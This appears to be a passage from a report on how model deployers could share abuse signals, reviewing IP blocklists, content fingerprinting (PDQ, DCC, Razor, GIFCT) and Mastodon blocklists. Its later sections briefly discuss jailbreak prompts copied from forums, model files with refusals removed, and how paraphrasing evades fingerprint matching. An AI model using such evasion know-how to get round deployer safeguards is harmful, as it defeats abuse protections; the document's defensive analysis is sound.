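Lists can also cover whole ranges of addresses as a matter of policy, without evidence of abuse. The Spamhaus Policy Block List passed one billion addresses, almost a quarter of the 4.3 billion possible under IPv4. It mostly covers connections, such as home broadband, whose users have no good reason to deliver mail directly.

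Traps would transfer to AI fairly easily. A deployer could run an open model server that no legitimate user knows about and record every address that sends it prompts. Policy ranges would be much harder to copy, because legitimate users reach models through home connections and rented servers.

### Blocking on one list or adding up several

A mail server can check its lists in turn and reject a message as soon as one of them has an entry. This is simple, but a wrong entry on any list is then enough to block a legitimate message. The server can instead treat a listing as one piece of evidence. SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, assigns points to each of its tests, adds up the points for the tests a message matches, and classifies the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. If a listing is worth 2 points, a message from a listed address needs another 3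 from its content or from other lists to be classified as spam.

Sinha and colleagues measured how four lists performed on more than a million messages that reached a university network over about ten days in June 2008. They used SpamAssassin's verdict as the correct answer. The last two rows of this table combine three of the lists, using the overlaps in the study:

| Rule | Spam caught | Legitimate mail wrongly flagged |
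|---|---|---|
| NJABL alone | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| SORBS alone | 35.2% | 9.5% |
| SpamCop alone | 65.1% | 2.3% |
| Spamhaus alone | 63.7% | 0.6% |
| Any of SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus | 78.9% | 11.4% |
| At least two of those three | 63.8% | 1.0% |

Blocking mail on the basis of a single listing catches the most spam but would have rejected about one legitimate message in nine. Requiring two listings removes most of those errors but performs no better than Spamhaus alone. Counting lists equally therefore wastes information when one is much more accurate than another. A weighted score lets the receiver give the more accurate list more points.

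The exact figures are less reliable than they look. SpamAssassin matched human judgement well on four hand-sorted mailboxes, with about 0.5% false positives and 4% to 6% of spam missed. But it probably uses blocklist entries as evidence, which would make the lists look better than they are. Raising SpamAssassin's threshold from 5 to 5.5 increased Spamhaus's apparent false-positive rate from 0.6% to 4.0%.

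A model host could combine a listing with a safety classifier in the same way. In the earlier example, only 8% of the classifier's alarms were right, because 0.1% of requests were abusive. If 10% of the requests from listed addresses were abusive, 91% of the same classifier's alarms on those requests would be right (0.09 / 0.099). The host could then respond more firmly to an alarm on a request from a listed address without refusing everyone who shares that address.

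### How much the lists miss

Blocklist coverage is low for some kinds of abuse and varies a lot between networks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of malicious addresses, nine of which covered scanners, machines that probe the internet for weaknesses. To check those nine, the researchers used a "telescope" of over 16 million mostly unused addresses, which almost nobody has a good reason to contact. It recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and the nine feeds together contained 1.7% of them. Even for scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, coverage was around 10%.

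*Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (Deri and Fusco, 2023) measured what share of the scanners reaching a network were on blocklists. The best of the six lists contained 50.5% of the scanners that reached an Italian service provider, but only 14.6% of those that reached a university in northern Europe. Combining it with two more lists raised these figures to just 50.9% and 14.7%. Deri and Fusco could not find any actively maintained lists for the newer IPv6 addresses.

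Newer results for botnets are better but vary between services. *BotScan* (2026) identified 382 malicious addresses by probing and checked them against three well-known services. On VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security companies, 300 of the addresses were flagged by at least one company. URLhaus listed 267. IBM X-Force rated 80 as malicious and 302 as benign, so a deployer relying on it alone would have let most of them through.

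Lists meant to cover the same threat often have little in common. Li and colleagues found that 73% of the addresses in scanning feeds appeared in only one feed, and for botnets, malware, exploits and spam the figure was over 97%. They saw much the same pattern in data from two years earlier. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked 1.2 million domains against the filtering services of Cisco, Quad9 and Cloudflare. At least one service flagged about 0.47% of them (roughly 5,700) as malicious, but only seven were blocked by all three. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) tested free domain lists on a week of real traffic and found no overlap between the results of two of them.

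Paid lists have the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* found very little overlap between commercial feeds. In 14 interviews, customers seemed to care less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time.

Low overlap could mean that each operator sees a different part of the problem, in which case a deployer gains by combining lists. It could also mean that many entries are wrong or trivial. The evidence is mixed. In a 2008 study, combining three spam lists caught noticeably more spam, but Deri and Fusco gained almost nothing by combining lists of scanners. Overlap also depends on whether one counts entries or traffic, since a few very active sources may appear on every list while thousands of minor ones appear on only one. In the 2008 study, Spamhaus and SpamCop both flagged 57% of the spam.

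### How late they are

Even accurate blocklists protect people less when entries are added late. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, an older study, tested blocklists on 191 phishing pages that were less than half an hour old. Most of the lists caught fewer than 20% of the pages at first, and after 12 hours the lists covered 47% to 83% of them. Most of the damage was probably done by then, because 63% of the phishing campaigns lasted less than two hours.

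Li and colleagues found that most feeds added a scanner's address a median of one to three days after the network telescope first detected it. The few entries that both paid feeds contained appeared in one vendor's feed about a month, on average, before the other's.

Few of these lists were updated fast enough to keep up with abusers. In Deri and Fusco's data, only 6% of scanners visited both the university and the service provider on the same day, but after one day 67% of the university's scanners had also reached the provider. After 13 days the figure was only 70%. A warning from the university would therefore have been most useful within hours. The same is likely true of someone who tries a harmful prompt on one model host after another, so the earlier estimate of a thousandfold gain from sharing abuse signals depends on updates that fast.

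### Who else a listing blocks

Some entries are mistakes. Li and colleagues found that 33 of their 47 feeds contained addresses that were unreachable from the internet when they were added, although a few spam feeds probably include such addresses deliberately. They also found addresses of very popular sites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, in 21 feeds. A company that automatically blocked every entry would have cut its staff off from tools they use daily.

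A listing can also be right about the abuse and still block legitimate users. In the 2008 study, SORBS had listed six of Google's mail servers, which had sent a lot of legitimate mail to the university. Sinha and colleagues noticed that Yahoo and AOL added the user's own IP address to messages written on their websites, so a list could target one user. Gmail did not, so a list could only block the whole server or nothing. The researchers were not sure that this explained the listing. Similarly, if a router forwards prompts without identifying its customers, a model host can only block all of the router's traffic or none of it.

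Home and mobile users often share IP addresses without knowing it. Because IPv4 addresses are scarce, many internet providers use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT) to put large groups of customers behind a single address. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), found shared addresses on about 60% of the 151 public blocklists they checked. They detected up to 78 people behind one listed address. For 68.5% of the shared addresses they detected only two, but they could count only people who were using the file-sharing network BitTorrent at the same time, so the true numbers are probably much higher. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users* (2025), put the number of users behind one address at hundreds or even thousands.

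Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, found that the company's customers limited traffic from CGNAT addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. But automated requests made up a smaller share of the traffic from CGNAT addresses, 7% on average compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Many of the people affected were therefore probably ordinary users who looked suspicious because so many of them shared an address.

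Giotsas and Fayed argue that the burden falls mainly on developing regions, which have fewer addresses per user. This is plausible but not settled. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, including Fayed, also used Cloudflare data in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (2026). They found that 5% of client addresses accounted for 55% of web requests, but that a country's historical shortage of addresses did not reliably predict how concentrated its traffic was.

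Other addresses pass from one customer to the next. If an address changes hands daily and a list keeps each entry for 30 days, the entry affects the abuser for one day and strangers for the other 29. List operators seem to take this into account to some extent. Ramanathan and colleagues found that such addresses stayed on lists for three days on average, compared with nine for all addresses, although some stayed for the full 44 days of the second measurement period. Of 65 network operators surveyed in the same study, 59% used lists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered a further question, 76% thought that changing addresses made lists less accurate.

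### What happens when a list closes

The Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL) started in 2003. According to Vamsoft's *DNSBL AHBL shuts down* (2014), its operators emptied it on 29 March 2014, so that every lookup came back clean. Many mail servers kept querying it anyway. That December its publisher, Brielle Bruns, gave a last warning, which *Reminder* (2014) reproduced, that from 1 January 2015 the public lists would contain every address on the internet. Any server that still rejected mail on the strength of AHBL would then reject all of it. (The AHBL website describes a private, invitation-only list that continued afterwards.)

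The operators wanted to cause a failure so obvious that administrators would remove the list. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) explains why this often doesn't work. Many servers use a list only as part of a score, so listing everyone adds the same number of points to every message. If the threshold is 5 and a listing is worth 2 points, the filter behaves as if the threshold had dropped to 3. It blocks more legitimate mail, but not enough for anyone to suspect a dead list. Many small servers also run unattended until the hardware fails.

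Gentler methods have worked no better. In CircleID's *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015), the operator of a small list describes how some administrators had misspelled the list's domain in their settings. The operator tried to get their attention by replying very slowly and by referring them to name servers that did not exist, but the queries continued. When network engineers discussed a special code to mean "this list has closed", a participant named Lewis pointed out that unwatched servers would keep querying whatever the reply was. He suggested directing their queries somewhere unreachable.

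Other lists closed in different ways. NJABL emptied its lists in 2013 and planned to point its name servers at unused addresses later, which gave administrators some time to adjust without blocking anyone's mail. DSBL's name servers kept answering for almost a year after it closed, then stopped. Huckaby's *DSBL Defunct* warned that mail servers might stall while waiting for replies. SORBS switched its servers off on 5 June 2024. *Blocked out*, from heise online, reported fears that spammers might take over the project and decide whose mail other people's servers reject.

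An abandoned list can start blocking everyone without any decision by its operator. If its domain expires, a company that trades in domains may buy it and point every possible name to an advertising page. Mail servers then read every lookup as a listing, as Spam Resource's *Dead DNSBLs* (2020) notes. In another case, Mark Jeftovic's DNS company took over a competitor and found an abandoned list among the customers' domains. The list was receiving more than 500 million queries a day on a free plan, and its owner did not answer email. Jeftovic's *RBL alert* (2014) announced that the company would make the list block everything, so its users, most of whom had never heard of the company, were about to lose their mail.

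Software can detect most of these failures by looking up two test addresses. Levine's document already requires every list of IPv4 addresses to contain 127.0.0.2 and omit 127.0.0.1.

| State of the list | Reply for 127.0.0.2 | Reply for 127.0.0.1 | Effect if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Listed | Not listed | None |
| Emptied | Not listed | Not listed | Abuse gets through unnoticed |
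| Lists everything | Listed | Listed | Blocks everyone, or distorts every score |
| Servers switched off | No reply | No reply | Delays, and usually no protection |

Word to the Wise says that mail servers almost never run such checks, so a tool for model deployers should run them by default, stop using any list that fails and tell the administrator. The checks won't catch a hostile new owner who keeps both test entries correct, so the tool should also suspend any list that suddenly matches far more traffic than usual. Each downloaded copy of a list should also have an expiry date, because the list's operator may not be around to withdraw it.

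The tool also needs to distinguish an error from a listing. Under Levine's document, software should treat any address code in the reply as a listing, but Spamhaus uses the code 127.255.255.254 to tell Oracle users that their query was not allowed. Software that follows the older rule literally would read this code as a listing for every sender. Spamhaus' *Querying the free DNSBLs via Oracle* warned that users who did nothing might lose some or all of their email. This problem arose with an active, well-run list, so checking for dead lists isn't enough.

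### What a model deployer could list

DNS lookups can carry other short identifiers as well as network addresses. Some mail lists already contain domain names, and a deployer could look up a code that stands for an account or a file in much the same way. An entry is most useful if it is expensive for the abuser to replace and few other people share it. The studies above cover network addresses and, to a lesser extent, files. The rest of this comparison is more of a judgement call:

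| What to list | Cost to the abuser of replacing it | Bystanders who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Often nothing | Up to thousands of people at once, and later whoever gets the address next |
| Account | A new email address or phone number | Few for a personal account, but every end user if it belongs to an application |
| Payment identifier | Some days for a new bank card, less for a stolen or prepaid one | Relatives or colleagues who use the card, or the victim of the theft |
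| API key | Seconds, if the account stays open | The key's owner, if somebody stole it |
| Altered model file | Seconds | People who use the same file for legitimate research |
| Host | Months for a business with customers, very little for a hijacked server | All of the host's customers |

**Network addresses** are the weakest choice on both counts. Padmanabhan found that customers of the French provider Orange could get off a blocklist by restarting their equipment, because almost every interruption gave them a new address. But deployers whose servers have no logins have nothing else to list. They could reasonably slow requests from listed addresses or apply a stricter classifier to them, and let entries expire within a day or two. An outright block makes more sense for the address of a single rented server, because it would affect few other people.

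**Accounts** can't be shared by username, because a username at one host doesn't identify the customer at another. The list would have to use something the customer keeps across hosts, such as an email address or phone number. As the earlier calculation showed, the list's value then depends on whether a new address or number costs the abuser $10 or ten cents. A host should also check what kind of customer it is listing. An application with 50,000 users may have only one account with the host, and listing that account because of one abusive user would cut off the other 49,999.

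**Payment identifiers** look better, since most people have only a few cards and banks check who their customers are. Professional criminals can use stolen cards, so such a list would mainly deter amateurs. It would also be the most sensitive list to share, so deployers would need a way to compare card numbers without revealing them.

**API keys** (the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to a host) are a poor fit for a general list. A key works only at the host that issued it, and publishing a stolen one would help other thieves use it. The NCSC's warning about illegal resellers of model access suggests that stolen keys matter, but it is probably best to tell the issuer privately so that it can cancel them.

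**Altered model files** are easy to identify exactly, because a hub or host can compute a short code from a file's contents and check it against a list. A listed file doesn't change, so entries need no expiry date. Li and colleagues also examined eight lists of this type for malware. In every list, less than 1% of the entries matched known legitimate software, though those matches included Windows' calculator. But the lists were far from complete. The largest had 944,257 entries, and more than 99.99% of those the researchers could compare appeared on no other list.

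Changing a single byte of a model file changes its identifying code. Reposting a model in a compressed format therefore changes the code too, even when the person isn't trying to evade a blocklist. A list of exact files would stop only unmodified copies, and only at hubs and hosts that choose to check it. It might still be worth having because it takes few resources to run and would rarely block the wrong file.

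**Hosts** are the hardest to replace. A company that rents out models has a name, a domain, contracts and paying customers, and would lose much of that by starting again. Routers and applications could look up a host before sending it traffic, and the threat of a listing might persuade the host to deal with abuse. But a wrong listing would also do the most damage, so listing a host should require stronger evidence than listing an address or an account.

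A list of hosts should identify them by company or domain, because unrelated services often share an IP address. Habib and colleagues found that fewer than 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org had an IP address to themselves. In 2022 Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block a handful of websites by IP address. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, and people in Austria lost access to thousands of other sites.

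## Recognising repeated content by its fingerprint

An abuser who gets a new address or account often sends the same content again, such as an advertisement, a photograph or a prompt copied from a forum. Deployers can recognise the repeat by its fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the content. A shared list of fingerprints lets one deployer warn others about content without passing it on. How much the list catches depends largely on how far the content can change before the code stops matching.

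### What a one-word change does

Exact fingerprints come from cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns a text or file of any length into 256 bits. Identical inputs always give the same fingerprint, while changing a single letter flips about half the bits. False matches practically never happen, but a small edit is enough to avoid a match. Cole (2026) explains in *Similarity at scale* that exact fingerprints can't match an image to the original once somebody has compressed it or converted it to another format.

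Fuzzy fingerprints tolerate small edits to a text. One method splits each text into overlapping groups of three words and measures the percentage of distinct groups that two texts share. For example, "Write an email from a bank asking the customer to confirm a password" contains 11 such groups. Replacing "bank" with "lender" changes three of them, so the two versions share eight of 14 distinct groups, or 57%. In a 300-word prompt, the same edit would leave 98% in common. Other fuzzy methods discard the parts of a message that tend to vary, such as names and random characters, and compute an exact code from the rest. The codes still match after edits to the discarded parts, but not after any other edit.

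Perceptual fingerprints record roughly how an image looks. In a simple version, software shrinks the image to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others, which gives 64 bits. To compare two images, it counts the bits that differ (the Hamming distance) and reports a match if the count is below a threshold. If the example prompt were part of a screenshot, replacing "bank" would affect only the few squares around that word.

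| Fingerprint | "Bank" becomes "lender" | Someone rewords the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A completely different code | A completely different code |
| Fuzzy (groups of three words) | 57% in common | Little or nothing in common |
| Perceptual (screenshot) | A few of 64 bits differ | Depends on the layout of the text, not on what it says |

None of these methods measures meaning. Adding "not" to a long text can reverse its sense while barely changing a fuzzy or perceptual fingerprint.

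### Counting copies of an email

The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) is a network of servers that count how many people have received the same email. "Checksum" is its word for a fingerprint. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse's *DCC(8)*, a manual page, describes how a mail system uses it:

1. The mail system computes several checksums of an incoming message, including two fuzzy ones.
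2. It sends the checksums to a nearby DCC server, along with the number of recipients. The message itself stays where it is.
3. The server adds this number to its running totals and replies with the total for each checksum.
4. The mail system writes the totals into the message's header.
5. If a total is above the mail system's own threshold, and the message is not on its whitelist of exempt mail, the mail system rejects or discards the message.

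If 400 mail systems have each reported a message with five recipients, the server returns a count of 2,000 recipients to the next system that checks that message. Servers share the checksums of bulk mail with one another and eventually delete old checksums.

A high total shows only that a message went to many people. Newsletters and order confirmations also go to many people, so each user has to exempt the bulk mail they want. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) tells users who complain about false positives that they are probably not seeing any, because it detects both wanted and unwanted bulk mail. For example, some internet providers sent millions of automatic replies thanking people for reporting spam, and DCC correctly counted those as bulk.

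This modest aim lets the system tolerate bad data. An angry recipient can report one message as though a million people had received it, but anyone who rejects bulk mail should already have exempted the legitimate senders. DCC also requires few resources. A mail system that handles 100,000 messages a day exchanges about 10 megabytes with the server, and smaller systems can use the public servers. If no server replies, the mail system delivers the message after a wait that can last about 16 seconds, which is acceptable for email but would be too long for a chatbot.

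Deployers could count prompts in much the same way. A jailbreak copied from a forum might appear at dozens of unrelated hosts within a day. But so would a popular homework question, or the fixed instructions that an application puts in front of every request. These would be harder to exempt than newsletters, because people know which newsletters they signed up for, while a host often doesn't know why its customers are sending a particular prompt.

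Many jailbreaks consist of fixed text into which each user inserts their own request, so a checksum of the whole prompt would be different every time. Deployers could compute a separate checksum for each paragraph, but some paragraphs may be too short for this to work. DCC omits its fuzzy checksums when a message is too short, and many prompts are shorter than a typical email.

### Reporting spam by its signature

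Vipul's Razor relies on people's judgement instead of a count. Its creator describes the system in *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005). When users receive spam, they log in and report it, and the software reduces the message to a set of fingerprints, which Razor calls signatures. It sends these to a nomination server, which gives each one a confidence value between -100 (legitimate) and 100 (spam), based on how many trusted users have reported the message and how reliable their earlier reports were. Users can also "revoke" a message they consider legitimate, which lowers the value.

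Once a signature's confidence passes a threshold, Vipul's Razor copies it to the catalogue servers. Other people's mail software computes the signatures of each incoming message and looks them up there. According to the project's description, some signatures are randomised to help detect spam that keeps changing.

Prakash said the free Razor software was about 90% accurate and the commercial versions, which used the same data but more kinds of signature, were at least 98% accurate. These are a developer's figures for his own products, but the difference suggests that the choice of fingerprint matters a lot even when the reports are the same. More than a million people were reporting spam to the network at the time.

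For a model deployer, the main difference between Razor and DCC is that Razor depends on people to notice and report spam, while DCC needs no human judgement until somebody writes a whitelist. Recipients of spam have an obvious reason to report it, but a person who sends a harmful prompt will not report it, so the reports would have to come from the deployer's staff or its classifier. Only 8% of the alarms from the classifier in the earlier example were right, so if the reports came from that classifier, the catalogue would soon fill up with harmless prompts.

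### Databases of known images and videos

Image fingerprinting is most established in child protection. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, is a perceptual method that companies use under licence. Meta publishes a newer one, PDQ, as open-source code, so any deployer can run it without asking permission. For video, Meta also publishes TMK+PDQF, which reduces a whole video to a 256-kilobyte signature, and vPDQ, which compares videos by how many similar frames they share.

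PDQ replaces the grid of grey squares with a discrete cosine transform, a calculation that separates an image's broad shapes from its fine detail. It keeps 256 bits, and a common setting counts two images as a match if no more than 31 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated images behaved like coin tosses, about 128 would differ on average, and the chance of 31 or fewer differing would be far below one in a trillion trillion. Real images are less random. Two scanned letters or two nearly blank frames can have similar broad shapes, so PDQ also gives each image a quality score, and software can ignore images with too little detail.

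Error rates are less well documented than one might expect. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown, 2022) notes that such methods have had little public evaluation, although companies have matched files by their content for decades. The paper tested PDQ, Apple's NeuralHash and the pHash library on a million images and seven kinds of altered copy.

Fingerprint matching is of little use without a reliable list. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, people assess each image and video before its fingerprint goes on the list. IWF's *All-time hash data* records 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse assessed in 2025. Of these, 317,101 were new additions to the list, according to IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, so IWF seems to have already known about more than a third of the material.

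Companies that use different fingerprinting methods can't compare their fingerprints directly. The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* describes a project that lets companies with different systems check videos against the database of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Deployers starting from scratch could avoid the problem by agreeing on one method.

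### The GIFCT database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit organisation that technology companies set up in 2017. Its database holds fingerprints ("hashes") of terrorist and violent extremist material. When a member finds such material on its platform, it computes the hash, adds labels that explain why the material qualifies, and uploads both. Other members then choose which hashes to look for and decide under their own rules what to do about a match.

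At the end of 2024, GIFCT had 33 members and its database held about 2.3 million hashes (GIFCT, 2025). These represented some 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files. There are more hashes than items because slightly different copies of the same item each have their own hash. Seven more companies, including Anthropic and GitHub, joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). That would make 40 members if none left, but members don't have to use the database.

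Small deployers would find it hard to join. Members must publish regular transparency reports, handle appeals from users and publicly commit to human rights. They must also sign a separate agreement to use the database. A hobbyist won't do all this, and a host with two employees is unlikely to.

The best information on errors comes from a tool that lets members comment on one another's hashes. By late 2022, 34,014 hashes had an opinion from at least one member besides the uploader (GIFCT, 2022). For about 2,000 of these (6%), the feedback indicated that the material did not meet GIFCT's criteria. GIFCT says this often reflects differences between companies' policies. It also warns against applying the 6% to the whole database, since members don't choose hashes to comment on at random. They may be more likely to comment when something looks wrong, in which case the overall error rate would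 be lower.

In one clear mistake, two hashes belonged to a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit. The member that had uploaded them removed them after another company commented. GIFCT could not have found this error by itself because it holds only the hashes and never sees the material. Even the member that uploaded a hash may be unable to check it, because companies eventually delete the content they remove. In some of these cases the member withdrew the hash to be safe, but GIFCT's general policy is to keep hashes after the original content is deleted.

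GIFCT also asked several members to review samples of their own hashes in 2022. They reported no significant quality errors, which is somewhat reassuring, although they were checking their own work. The share of hashes with feedback from other members has hardly grown, from 1.63% in 2022 to about 2% at the end of 2024, though most of that feedback expressed agreement.

### When the same content can be lawful or unlawful

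Fingerprint lists work best for material that is unlawful no matter who posts it or why. Images of child sexual abuse nearly meet this condition in almost every country. Once a trained person has classified an image correctly, the classification holds for every copy, so a platform can act on a match without knowing anything else about the post.

Terrorist material is different, because a supporter, a journalist and a historian can all post the same video with the same fingerprint, but only the supporter's post may break the rules. Tech Against Terrorism, which maintains a separate list of 213,512 hashed items, says that context often determines whether such material violates a platform's policies or the law. GIFCT narrows the problem by limiting what members can add to its list. The list began with material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list and later added attackers' own recordings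 and manifestos, but it excludes bystander footage.

Even so, much of the database depends on judgement. About 91% of GIFCT's hashes have a label for the type of behaviour, and roughly three quarters of those labels are "glorification of terrorist acts". Whether a post glorifies an attack often depends on the words around the image, which the hash doesn't include.

Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion of the risks of using shared hashes. Definitions of terrorism vary between countries, and a list made for one purpose can gradually be used for others. Platforms may delete videos that would have been evidence of a crime. Smaller platforms have fewer people to review matches, so they are more likely to act on a bad one. However, one participant thought not using shared hashes probably carried larger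 risks to human rights, particularly for children.

Intimate images fall in between. Whether a photograph is lawful can depend on whether the person in it agreed to its publication. But the answer is the same for most copies, and that person can provide it. StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people submit fingerprints of their own images. In May 2026 the UK regulator, Ofcom, recommended that certain online services check uploads against StopNCII's database or one at least as good (*Statement*, 2026).

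This approach requires trusting whoever submits the fingerprint. Under Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, a service should have people review a larger share of matches if nobody has verified the fingerprints, or if it has set its matching to catch as many altered copies as possible. Most small deployers have no reviewers, so they would need verified lists and strict matching thresholds, and would have to accept missing more harmful content.

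### What fingerprints can recognise in AI systems

Detecting **known illegal images** is the clearest use of fingerprints. Hosts whose models edit pictures or answer questions about them could check every upload against a child-protection list before the model processes it. Developers and deployers could also check the images they collect for training.

A newly generated image has no earlier copy, so its fingerprint will not be on any list. MEXC's *Amount of AI-enabled child sexual abuse imagery increased in 2025* (2026), a reposted news report, says IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Their fingerprints can help social networks stop those files from spreading. The fingerprints do little for the host of an image generator, because the same request will produce a different image next time. That host needs a classifier that assesses what each image shows.

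**Altered model files** no longer match a list of exact fingerprints once somebody compresses them. A fingerprint that tolerated small differences in the weights might still match after compression, as a PDQ fingerprint can still match a photograph after it is resized. But removing a model's refusals may also change its weights only slightly. A fingerprint loose enough to match a compressed copy of the altered model could therefore match the original too, and most people who use the original have done nothing wrong.

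**Prompts copied word for word** are the easiest text to match. A deployer can convert a prompt to lower case and remove extra spaces, then look up an exact fingerprint of the result. This would catch people who paste a published jailbreak without editing it, probably including many of the least skilled abusers. It would also catch researchers testing whether the jailbreak still works. Like the terrorist video, the prompt can have a legitimate use, so a match better justifies a review than an account closure.

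Paraphrasing defeats both exact and fuzzy fingerprints. The prompt "Draft a note in which a lender tells clients to verify their login details" means nearly the same thing as the prompt about the bank but shares no group of three words with it. Abusers can ask a language model for a hundred such paraphrases.

### Matching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes from a text. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two embeddings **a** and **b** by their cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A deployer could store the embeddings of known abusive prompts, compute the embedding of each new prompt, and flag the prompt if its similarity to any stored embedding is above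 a threshold such as 0.9.

The idea is older than current language models. Prakash told Haskins about Cloudmark Immunity, a commercial spam filter that represented each message as a point in a high-dimensional space and classified new mail by the known messages nearby. The filter could learn from a single example, which would help small deployers, who rarely see enough abuse to train a classifier. One host could report a new jailbreak in the morning, and others could recognise rewordings of it the same day.

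Matching by embedding produces different errors from matching against an exact list, because embeddings tend to capture a text's subject better than its purpose. "How do I guess someone's password?" and "How do I stop someone guessing my password?" use similar words about the same subject, so their embeddings may well be close together. A threshold loose enough to catch most paraphrases of the first question is then likely to catch the second too.

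False matches also become more common as the list grows. Suppose a harmless prompt has a one in 10 million chance of falsely matching any particular entry. With 1,000 entries, a host that handles a million requests a month would get about 100 false matches. With 100,000 entries it would get about 10,000, as many as the classifier in the earlier example. The real increase would probably be slower, because abusive prompts resemble one another and many new entries would match many of the same prompts as old ones.

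Deployers who pool their entries would therefore need to retest their thresholds as the list grows. They would also have to use the same version of the same embedding model, because embeddings from different models can't be meaningfully compared. An embedding can also reveal more about the original text than an exact code does, which makes it riskier to share.

Given these errors, rather than refuse a matching prompt outright, a deployer would do better to send it to a slower classifier that reads a policy. That classifier can read the whole request and distinguish a question about guessing passwords from one about protecting them.

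## Combining lists from sources that disagree

Deployers who pool blocklists or fingerprints will disagree about what to include, sometimes because one of them has made a mistake and sometimes because their standards differ. Administrators of Mastodon servers have dealt with both problems for years without a central authority, and have tried several rules for combining their lists. These rules work much less well when administrators copy from one another's lists, which is hard for outsiders to detect.

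### How Mastodon servers block each other

Mastodon, like Pleroma, is a free program for running an independent social media instance. Thousands of these instances exchange posts in a network called the fediverse. An administrator can delete posts and close accounts only on their own instance. If another instance tolerates harassment, the administrator can silence it, which hides its posts from people who don't already follow the authors, or suspend it, which ends all contact.

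Shared lists arose because new administrators didn't know whom to block. IFTAS, an organisation that supports fediverse moderators, says hate speech, spam and illegal content have overwhelmed new servers. The artist Marcia X started the hashtag #FediBlock so people could warn one another about bad servers, and some administrators began to publish whole lists.

Blocking an instance affects everyone on it. Fediverse Report describes how other servers cut off the Fosstodon instance, or threatened to, after someone published right-wing Reddit posts apparently written by one of its moderators. Owncast, a streaming software project that only had an account there, received messages saying that people would see it as Nazi unless it moved.

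### What administrators publish, and what they want

In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon instances with at least 10 active users. Only 364 (20.1%) published their blocklists on their "About" pages, and 169 of those gave reasons. Larger instances published their blocklists more often (45.3% of those with at least 1,000 active users, compared with 13.9% of those with 10 to 24). The overall figure probably understates sharing, because some administrators show their lists only to members or trusted colleagues.

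Among the 169 instances that gave reasons, 69.8% mentioned spam, 50.3% harassment or trolling, and 33.7% child abuse material. But 23.7% mentioned Facebook or its owner Meta, and 21.9% adult content, which other administrators might allow. Someone who merges the lists without their reasons can't tell warnings about abuse from preferences like these.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people, nearly all of whom ran or moderated instances. The interviewees disagreed about over-blocking. One thought a mistaken block caused at most a temporary loss of contact, which was much less serious than exposing users to harassment. Another called blocking a "serious responsibility" because it affected the whole community. Some worried about new instances whose administrators were still learning to moderate, or about organised complaints against queer users. One didn't want to block an entire community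 based on somebody else's moral judgement.

People turned to shared lists anyway because they had limited time. The owner of a small instance had no time to keep a list up to date and relied on FediCheck, which applies IFTAS's lists automatically. Another participant blocked instances early, expecting that their users would otherwise harass people a few months later and the instances would end up blocked anyway. Even a participant who preferred to check every instance by hand would consider a shared list if neo-Nazi instances appeared too quickly to review.

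Experienced moderators hesitated to trust outside lists that lacked evidence. They wanted to know who had made each block, when and why, and whether it came from another list. Recording this takes time, so administrators often skip public explanations.

Seven of the 12 participants liked the category filters in a prototype the researchers showed them. Approval of a demonstration is weak evidence, and such a small group can't represent the whole fediverse. But the participants' requests for reasons and categories fit the finding that most instances publish neither.

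### Four ways to combine judgements

| List or service | How an instance gets listed | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tier-0 | Its maintainer has blocked it, and so have at least 15 of 27 other sources, with some exceptions | A starting point for fairly strict instances |
| CARIAD | At least 51% of the observed providers block it, and IFTAS approves the entry | A minimum list for new administrators |
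| The Bad Space | At least two communities have flagged it | Protecting marginalised people |
| Fediseer | Depends on whose judgements the administrator selects | Letting administrators choose whom to trust |

A moderator called Seirdy created **Tier-0**. *My Fediverse blocklists* (Seirdy, 2023) explains that every entry must also be on Seirdy's much longer personal blocklist. Seirdy uses the other 27 lists to narrow it down. An entry with 10 votes can be added after extra review, and instances that pose severe risks, such as those whose staff tolerate child abuse material, can bypass the vote. Seirdy has also left out a few controversial instances that had enough votes. Tier-0 has over 350 entries, so Seirdy publishes a shorter list called FediNuke for administrators who want to block only the most severe and notorious cases.

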